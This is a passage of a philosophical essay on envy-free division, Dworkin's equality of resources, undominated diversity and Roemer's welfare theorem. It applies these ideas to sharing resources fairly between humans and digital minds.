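One response is to auction everybody's labour along with the land. Suppose Adrian and Claude have 100 clamshells each, and other people would pay 90 for Adrian's working time and 10 for Claude's. Adrian would rather write poetry than farm. To be free to write, he must spend 90 clamshells on his own time, which leaves him 10 for everything else. Claude buys his own time for 10 and has 90 left, so Adrian now envies Claude. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and kept labour out of the auction.

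Miriam Cohen Christofidis disputes this in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004). She argues that Dworkin did not describe the labour auction fully enough, and that the talented need not envy the untalented in it. She also argues that by departing from the envy test, Dworkin allows an inequality between the two groups that egalitarians cannot justify.

For talents and disabilities, Dworkin replaced the test with hypothetical insurance, partly because nobody can hand over a talent. Clayton mentions the alternative of applying the envy test to personal and external resources together, which makes it a comparison of something close to whole lives. The economist Fleurbaey (2008), in *To Envy or To Be Envied?*, gives a formula for this. Let x stand for a party's transferable resources, y for the traits it is not responsible for, such as its body and native abilities,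 and z for what it is responsible for, including its preferences. A division passes if, for every pair of parties i and j,

u(x_i, y_i, z_i) ≥ u(x_j, y_j, z_i).

Party i imagines having j's resources and j's traits, but z_i appears on both sides, so i judges both lives by its own values.

### Eighty years or four hundred

Suppose a human will live for 80 years on 10 hectares of land, and a digital mind will run for 40 years on 0.1 units of compute, ten times as fast as a human brain. If running faster gives the digital mind proportionately more experience, which is open to dispute, it will have 400 years of experience to the human's 80.

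Whether she would swap lives while keeping her own values depends on what she wants time for. If she wants to watch her grandchildren grow up, the digital life is too short in calendar time and would separate her from them. An hour's dinner with the family would feel like ten hours to her, most of it spent waiting for the next word. If she wants to work through the unsolved problems of mathematics, she may well prefer 400 years of thinking to 80. The digital mind may likewise want time to finish a long proof, or to see what becomes of a forest it has looked after.

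The table assumes that each party cares about one kind of time and that nothing else about the two lives matters enough to change its choice.

| The human counts | The digital mind counts | Would the human swap? | Would the digital mind swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Years of experience | No | No |
| Years of experience | Years of experience | Yes | No |
| Calendar years | Calendar years | No | Yes |
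| Years of experience | Calendar years | Yes | Yes |

The lives are the same in every row, but only the first row passes the envy test. This pass is not trivial, because each party can use what the other has and has a reason for preferring its own. The human would be indifferent between the two lives if the digital mind's 40 years doubled, and the digital mind would be indifferent if the human's 80 years became 400.

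Suppose each party also takes on the other's values. In the first row, the human would judge by years of experience and prefer the digital life, while the digital mind would judge by the calendar and prefer the human one, so each would envy the other. In the last row, both would stop envying. But each party's answer is now just the other's original opinion of the two lives, so the divider learns nothing new by asking.

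A more useful comparison would set each life, as judged by the values of the party living it, against the other life judged in the same way. This changes the last z_i in Fleurbaey's formula to z_j, so i would pass if

u(x_i, y_i, z_i) ≥ u(x_j, y_j, z_j).

Swapping whole lives means comparing 80 calendar years for someone who values calendar time with 400 years of experience for someone who values experience. This makes sense only if the function u can rank lives led by different values. If all the parties share that function, each life must rank at least as high as the other, so the two must be equal. The envy test then requires equal well-being, the sort of standard Dworkin meant it to replace.

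### Choosing a life and judging it to be better

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) gives an example in which the difference between these comparisons decides who gets help. Fred loves fishing, which he can afford to do as much as he likes. Paul loves photography, which is too expensive for him. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it. Their resources pass the envy test, yet Paul's life is much less pleasant than Fred's, and Cohen thinks equality requires subsidizing Paul's photography.

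Dworkin was willing to treat a taste as a handicap if the person wished he did not have it. Cohen answers that Paul regrets that photography is expensive but may still be glad to be a photographer.

Paul would not take Fred's holdings, since he has no use for a fishing rod. He might also refuse Fred's holdings together with Fred's love of fishing, because he does not want to become indifferent to photographs. But he may agree that Fred's life is going better than his own, and his claim for a subsidy, if he has one, rests on this last judgment. According to Clayton, Dworkin replied by separating what caused someone's disadvantage from who should bear its cost. On this view, even if Paul did not choose his taste, it does not follow that other people should pay for it.

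A parent who loves a difficult child may judge another parent's life to be better and still refuse to swap. Suppose a father has slept badly for ten years and given up most of his friends to look after his son. His neighbour's daughter is easy to look after, and the neighbour has time for her work and her garden. The father would never exchange his son for her daughter, but he can say without disloyalty that the neighbour has had the easier life, and perhaps the better one. He probably envies her if envy means judging that her life goes better, but he doesn't if it means choosing to swap.

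On Parr's version of the test, the father is disadvantaged only if he envies his neighbour's opportunities, so his claim to help depends on what we mean by envy. It seems reasonable to go by his judgement of those opportunities rather than his willingness to swap lives. He needs a night nurse, and it would be perverse to refuse him one because he loves his son too much to give him up.

Attachment to one's own life can have the same effect on a much larger scale. A human may refuse to become a digital mind because she would lose her family, or because she would no longer be herself. Multiplying the digital mind's 400 years by a hundred would not change her answer. This is a second way to pass the envy test trivially. She understands the other life, could live it, and may even rank it above her own, but she would refuse it however good it was, so her refusal is no evidence that the two are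 equally well off.

The effect need not be the same on both sides. Evolution gave most humans a strong attachment to their own survival and to particular people, and a digital mind might have neither attachment. A mind that did not care about remaining itself would swap for any life even slightly better by its own values. A divider who counts only willingness to swap will find that this mind envies people barely better off than it is, while the human envies nobody. The mind would get the compensation because it was less attached to its life, even if the human was much worse off.

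### Who could judge both lives

Judging that another life goes better avoids the problem of attachment, but it requires somebody who can compare the lives. John Stuart Mill proposed one kind of judge in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that if all or almost all people who know two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is better. A pig may be content with its own life, but it can't compare its pleasures with a human's because it knows only its own.

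Nobody has been both a farmer and a digital mind. The closest case would be a copy of a farmer's brain that ran on a computer at ten times the speed and remembered the farm. If the copy reported that farming now seemed unbearably slow, it might have learned something about farming, or it might have lost the patience to enjoy it. Mill faced the same difficulty with people who knew the higher pleasures but drifted towards the lower ones, and he explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher. Someone would have to judge whether the copy had suffered a similar loss, and the result would depend on that judgement as much as on the copy's experience. The copy would also have experienced digital life only as a sped-up human, which may be a poor guide to the life of a mind that engineers designed from scratch.

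Other economists tried to do without direct experience. Kenneth Arrow, in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, discussed judgements he called extended sympathy, of the form "it is better to be this person in this situation than that person in that one". Amartya Sen formalized them in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), where a judge ranks pairs, each made up of a person and a situation. Sen also required the judge to respect other people's tastes. When she compares two situations for the same person, she must rank them as that person does.

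Under Sen's requirement, every judge must agree that it is better to be the human with 10 hectares than the human with one, if the human thinks so. Every judge must also agree that it is better to be the digital mind with 0.2 units of compute than with 0.1, if the digital mind thinks so. But respecting their tastes does not settle whether it is better to be the human with 10 hectares or the digital mind with 0.1 units. Two judges could both meet Sen's requirement and still disagree about that, and each party would probably be one of the judges.

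Serge-Christophe Kolm held that people's tastes differ because their circumstances differ, including their upbringing and their bodies. He thought the disagreement would disappear if the description of a life included everything that makes tastes differ, because the preferences that remain, which he called fundamental, are the same for everyone. Fleurbaey's formula has this form, since the function u is the same for everybody and people differ only in x, y and z.

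The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose one sister grew up by the sea, the other grew up in the mountains, and each wants to stay where she grew up. They can agree that each would have the other's preference if they had changed places as children, and still disagree about which childhood led to the better life.

Kolm's proposal is also less plausible for digital minds. Humans have similar nervous systems and many of the same needs, so much of what they want plausibly has a common source. A single function covering humans and digital minds would have to rank every kind of life an engineer could build, including lives with preferences no human has ever had.

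An even more basic objection to complete swaps is that nobody would survive one. Suppose the human took on the digital mind's body, memories, abilities, values and lifespan, and it took on hers. Afterwards there would be one human with 80 years on 10 hectares and one digital mind with 40 years on its chips, exactly as before, so neither of them has anything to choose between.

One can avoid this by letting the human keep something, such as her memories and affections. But then she is considering what it would be like for a human who misses her family to wake up inside a computer, rather than the digital mind's life, and she probably wouldn't want that. The digital mind would imagine being confined to a slow body that gets tired and hungry. Such swaps make both parties more likely to refuse, and so make the envy test easier to pass, for reasons that have little to do with how well either of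 them is living.

The objection does not affect judgements in the same way. Someone can think that Mozart had a better life than Salieri without supposing that she could have been either of them. So if whole-life comparisons make sense at all, they make most sense as judgements. But the two parties may judge differently, or either may have no view, like the mind that could not compare orchards with running time.

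### When each would rather be the other

The risk so far has been that the envy test is too easy to pass. It can also become impossible to pass once it includes traits that nobody can transfer.

In the last row of the table, the human wants the digital mind's 400 years of experience, and the digital mind wants the human's 80 calendar years. Suppose there are also 100 units of energy to divide, which both can use. The human would stop preferring the digital mind's life only if she got at least 30 more units than it did, and the digital mind would stop preferring hers only if it got at least 20 more than she did. They cannot both get the larger share, so at least one of them envies the other however the energy is divided.

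If the two parties could exchange their lifespans, both would be happy. Because they cannot, the divider can only choose how to split the energy. Pazner and Schmeidler found this kind of problem in 1974 for people who produce things with different skills, and Fleurbaey showed in 1994 that it also arises when there is only a fixed stock to divide.

Some divisions could pass if the envy went only one way. Suppose the human still needs 30 units more than the digital mind to avoid envying it, and the digital mind could have up to 40 units less than her without envying her. Then any gap between 30 and 40 units passes. She could have 65 units and the digital mind 35, for example. But if she needed 120 units more, the stock would be too small and no division would pass. Fleurbaey identifies both causes of failure, which are very large differences in traits and disagreement about what the traits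 are worth.

When nothing passes, the divider can still look for the division that comes closest. One measure is how much extra energy each party would need to stop envying the other. These are the figures for the case where each envies the other:

| Energy for the human / the digital mind | Extra the human would need | Extra the digital mind would need | Number who envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
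| 50 / 50 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| 52.5 / 47.5 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 65 / 35 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the fewest parties who envy somebody, but the remaining envy in those rows is twice as strong as anyone's in the third. Fleurbaey criticises counting envious parties because it ignores how strong their envy is. A divider who wants to make the strongest envy as weak as possible would choose 52.5 and 47.5. Fleurbaey prefers to add up the extra amounts, because in his model this treats parties with the same traits alike, which minimising the strongest envy does not always do. In this example the total is 50 in every row, so adding up the amounts doesn't favour any of them.

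Digital minds may escape some of these problems because engineers can change their traits. If compute rather than worn-out hardware limits the digital mind to 40 years, it could run at five times human speed for 80 years on the same total compute. It would still have 400 years of experience, and it would no longer want the human's calendar years. The human cannot slow down and live longer, so she would still envy it. But the envy would go only one way, and the divider might be able to compensate her.

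### Undominated diversity

Another response is to use a weaker rule than the envy test. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested one in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) for deciding when people's genetic endowments are unequal in a way that matters. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs extended it to the combination of abilities and external resources, notably in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), and called it undominated diversity. One party's endowment dominates another's if everybody, including the worse-off party, would prefer it. A division is acceptable if no endowment dominates another.

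Van Parijs wanted society to pay everybody the highest unconditional income it could sustain. It would first compensate people with disabilities until, whoever they were compared with, at least one person no longer thought them worse off.

In the example where each party envies the other, undominated diversity accepts every row of the table. At 50 units each, the human and the digital mind each think their own life is worse, so neither life dominates. If she had 70 units and it had 30, both would prefer her life, and the division would fail. The rule therefore allows any division between 40 / 60 and 65 / 35. The divider can find the limits of this wide range without a common scale for the two lives.

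The weakness of undominated diversity is that one dissenter is enough to satisfy it. Ella regrets being deaf. If a thousand people would all rather hear but Dan would not, being able to hear does not dominate being deaf, and Ella has no claim to compensation. The envy test would have upheld her complaint because it uses only her own ranking.

Van Parijs was aware of this and required that the dissenter's ranking be genuine and informed, which rules out a person who is pretending or who misunderstands what deafness is like. The requirement is a much weaker safeguard when somebody can create the dissenter. Suppose a company runs a thousand digital minds on faulty chips that keep scrambling their memories, and 999 of them would rather have working chips. The company only has to train the last one to like having its memories scrambled. That mind would sincerely prefer its life and know all the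 facts about it, so the company would owe the rest nothing.

Fleurbaey adds that undominated diversity can accept divisions with envy even when envy-free ones exist. This can happen with three or more parties, because a third party's disagreement can be enough to excuse one party's envy of another. He describes a rule that minimizes the size of the group who agree that someone is worse off. He also proposes a finer ranking, which gives each case of envy a number equal to how many parties share the envious one's view, then reduces the largest numbers first. Under this ranking, one dissenter changes the figure for the faulty chips from 1,000 to 999, so the complaint remains almost as serious. But Shulman and Bostrom's point about rapid copying applies here too, because anyone who can run another thousand copies of a mind can add a thousand opinions to its side.

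Fleurbaey's ranking chooses an envy-free division whenever there is one, and it gives equal resources to parties with equal traits. It does not always give equal well-being to parties who have the same values but different traits. Fleurbaey shows that when values and traits vary enough, no rule can always meet both equality requirements, so a divider has to favour one. Equal resources for equal traits preserves differences that come from people's own values, while equal well-being for equal values removes differences that come from their traits.

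### Counting the capacity for welfare

If bodies and talents belong in the bundle, the capacity for happiness may belong there too. Some people get a great deal of happiness from very little, and others stay gloomy whatever they have. A greater capacity for happiness looks like another natural advantage that nobody earned. The economist John Roemer proved in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986) that anyone who counts this capacity as a resource, and accepts a few other conditions, has to equalise welfare.

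Roughly, he requires that the division be efficient, that parties in identical positions do equally well, and that nobody end up worse off because there is more to share. He also requires consistency. Suppose a divider shares out some energy along with a hidden resource, such as whatever in the brain produces enjoyment. If she then treats the hidden resource as part of each person and divides only the energy, everybody should get the same energy as before.

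To illustrate the proof, suppose a human gets one unit of welfare from each unit of energy, a digital mind gets four, and there are 100 units of energy.

1. The consistency condition allows Roemer to ignore what the goods are and look only at the pairs of welfare levels that a division could produce.
2. Consider first a different problem, in which each party could reach a welfare of 80 but no more, whatever the other got. The two are in identical positions, so they should do equally well. Efficiency, even in its weak form, then requires 80 each.
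3. The 100 units of energy make all of those outcomes possible and some others too. Since nobody should lose when there is more to share, each party must still get at least 80.
4. Only one division of the energy does this. The human gets 80 units and the digital mind gets 20, and both have a welfare of 80.

An equal split of the 100 units of energy would have given the human a welfare of 50 and the digital mind 200. On Roemer's argument, the digital mind already had the larger share of resources because of its greater ability to turn energy into welfare, so it should get less energy to compensate. A utilitarian would instead give it all the energy because of that same ability.

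A resource egalitarian can accept the proof's reasoning and still resist its conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions. The easiest to reject is the assumption that the capacity for welfare is a resource. Cohen, who wants to compensate for some shortfalls in welfare, notes that one could regard an unfortunate capacity for welfare as a lack of resources, but adds that nobody can do so and still keep equality of resources distinct from equality of welfare. Dworkin needs that distinction, so he cannot count people's capacity for enjoyment as a resource.

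The third condition is also open to doubt. In the second step, the human had a welfare of 80 in a problem that was nothing like sharing energy with a digital mind. Someone who favours equal shares of energy can deny that this entitles her to 80 in the real problem.

The rule gives an odd answer when the parties need different resources. Suppose a human gets one unit of welfare from each of 100 hectares, and a digital mind gets one unit from the only unit of compute. Equal welfare gives the human one hectare and leaves 99 idle. Weak efficiency permits this, because no other division would make both better off. Most people who favour equal welfare would presumably let her have the other 99 hectares, since the digital mind has no use for them. But that breaks the third condition, because if the two then found a way to turn land into compute, they would have more to share, and equalising their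 welfare would leave the human with less than before.
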